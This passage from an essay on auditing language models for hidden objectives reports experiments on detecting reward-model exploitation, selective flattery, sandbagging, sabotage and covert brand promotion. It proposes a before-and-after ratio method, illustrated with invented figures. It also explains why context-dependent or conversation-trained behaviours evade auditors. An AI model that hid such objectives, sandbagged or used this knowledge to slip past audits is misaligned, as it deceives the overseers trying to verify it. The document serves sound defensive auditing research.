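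An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added one tool at a time:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
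| Chat, plus many answers that the investigator's side begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. Varied questions therefore seem to matter more than varied answers. The honesty adjustment did harm because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

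Through chat alone, the investigator could find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. Chat usually failed to reveal behaviours that depended on the situation. One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this until it could see the model write user messages, in which the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. It then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that were easier to audit.

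Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations. For the hardest group, no tool did much better than chat. Since every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, the rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

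In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. On the *AuditBench* models, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best tool in the table.

The researchers also attached the add-on to the Llama model that exploits reward models. With the add-on, the model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but none of its answers mentioned an aim of getting high scores. This may be because the add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model. Someone who read the 16 descriptions might be able to work out for themselves what the biases had in common.

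Harder cases involve sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could on certain tasks. In one blind game, auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging and on which tests, and they got only one of the five right. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to two of the sandbagging models. Some form of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of its answers about these models, compared with 15.8% of its answers about similar models that had other faults. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2 per answer, and the add-on did not correctly describe what either model was doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that methods that look promising after a game is over, when researchers know the answers, might not have won it.

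Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an AI auditor correctly identified three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

### Sameness where the context should make a difference

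In all these experiments, the hidden objective showed in one feature of the model's behaviour that stayed the same across contexts that should have changed it, but had varied with context before training. The models that leaned towards cakes did so on texts about any subject, and the flattering models flattered users whatever they had said. The overall variety of a model's behaviour was a poor guide to whether it had such an objective.

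To measure this, an auditor can pick a feature of an answer, such as whether it mentions a certain brand, and calculate for each kind of context

share of answers with the feature after training / share with the feature before training

A ratio far above 1 in contexts where the feature has no business appearing is a reason to look further.

Suppose a company trains a chat assistant, and afterwards the assistant recommends one brand of protein drink in 30% of its conversations, up from 2%. Its users raise ten topics equally often, two of which (cookery and fitness) have something to do with drinks. For comparison, suppose another assistant has merely learned from a website about sports nutrition. All the figures are invented:

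| | Before training | The assistant that promotes the drink | The assistant that learned about nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the drink when the topic is cookery or fitness | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| Recommends it on the other eight topics | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Recommends it overall | 2% | 30% | 6.8% |
| Effective number of topics | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number of outcomes (recommends it or not) | 1.10 | 1.84 | 1.28 |

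Topic entropy is the same in every column because users choose the topics. The last row would mislead someone who expects a hidden objective to reduce variety. Almost no conversations contained the recommendation before training and nearly a third do now, so the outcomes have become more varied. The two trained assistants look identical in conversations about cookery and fitness. But when users ask about tax or a bereavement, one assistant recommends the drink 30 times as often as before training, while the other recommends it no more often.

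A few conversations are enough to detect a change this large. A recommendation is 15 times as probable at a rate of 30% as at 2%, and a conversation without one is about 0.71 times as probable. Three recommendations in ten conversations therefore give a likelihood ratio of 15³ × 0.714⁷, or about 320, in favour of the higher rate.

This assumes the auditor was already watching for the drink. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to check thousands of brands, phrases and opinions. A feature that normally appears in 2% of conversations has about a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in 30 or more out of 1,000 by luck. Among 10,000 such features, roughly 200 would seem to have risen from 2% to at least 3%. Luck would almost never raise one to 30%, so the method works better for large changes than for subtle ones.

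Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, automated a search of this kind. Their method feeds unrelated text to a model and to its earlier version, and lists the tokens whose scores training has raised most at each position. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The recommended settings use the top 100 tokens at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts. A word that training has made more likely across these 30,000 positions stands out, even if the model rarely writes it.

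For the Llama model that exploits reward models, the search's top words included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum" and "decimal". Its results pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colours, which match a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. The method was also more robust than Minder and colleagues' at every proportion of ordinary text that researchers mixed into the training data.

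The words identify the subjects of the biases more than their aims. "Chocolate" comes from a bias in favour of chocolate and "Hindi" from a bias against English loanwords in Hindi answers, but the list doesn't show the direction of either bias. Some of the sameness is also accidental. In a model trained on synthetic documents about cakes and computer code, one group of raised tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the documents had headings in capitals.

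Some objectives affect behaviour only in certain contexts, so averaging over all contexts dilutes their effect. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, which they did on relevant prompts but not on comparison prompts. If one conversation in a hundred concerned desserts, and the model promoted the brand in all of those, the overall rate would be 1%. An auditor would have to compare the two versions of the model within each topic, and desserts would have to be one of the topics.

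The comparison also depends on the earlier version not having the hidden behaviour. If it did, the ratio would be 1 and the behaviour would not stand out. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar with two behaviours. The model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the add-on had been trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been present throughout.

The comparison also has to use the same prompts for both versions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to invent scenarios that might tempt a model to cheat on coding tasks, and a panel of other models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. Letting the auditor read records of the model's earlier behaviour on a related test raised one average score from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of the increase also appeared when it read only the abstract of the paper describing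 that test. With a different pair of models, giving the auditor real software to work from lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The models under test had not changed, so an auditor who wrote new scenarios for each version could mistake the effect of the new scenarios for a change in the model.

Even a clean comparison would show only that training had made the assistant recommend the drink. The assistant might be trying to increase sales, or it might have picked up a verbal habit from a website full of advertisements. To find out which, the auditor could change the value of the result, as Adams and Dickinson did with the rats. The auditor could tell the assistant that the manufacturer has stopped making the drink and now sells a protein bar. An assistant trying to make money for the manufacturer should then switch to recommending the bar.
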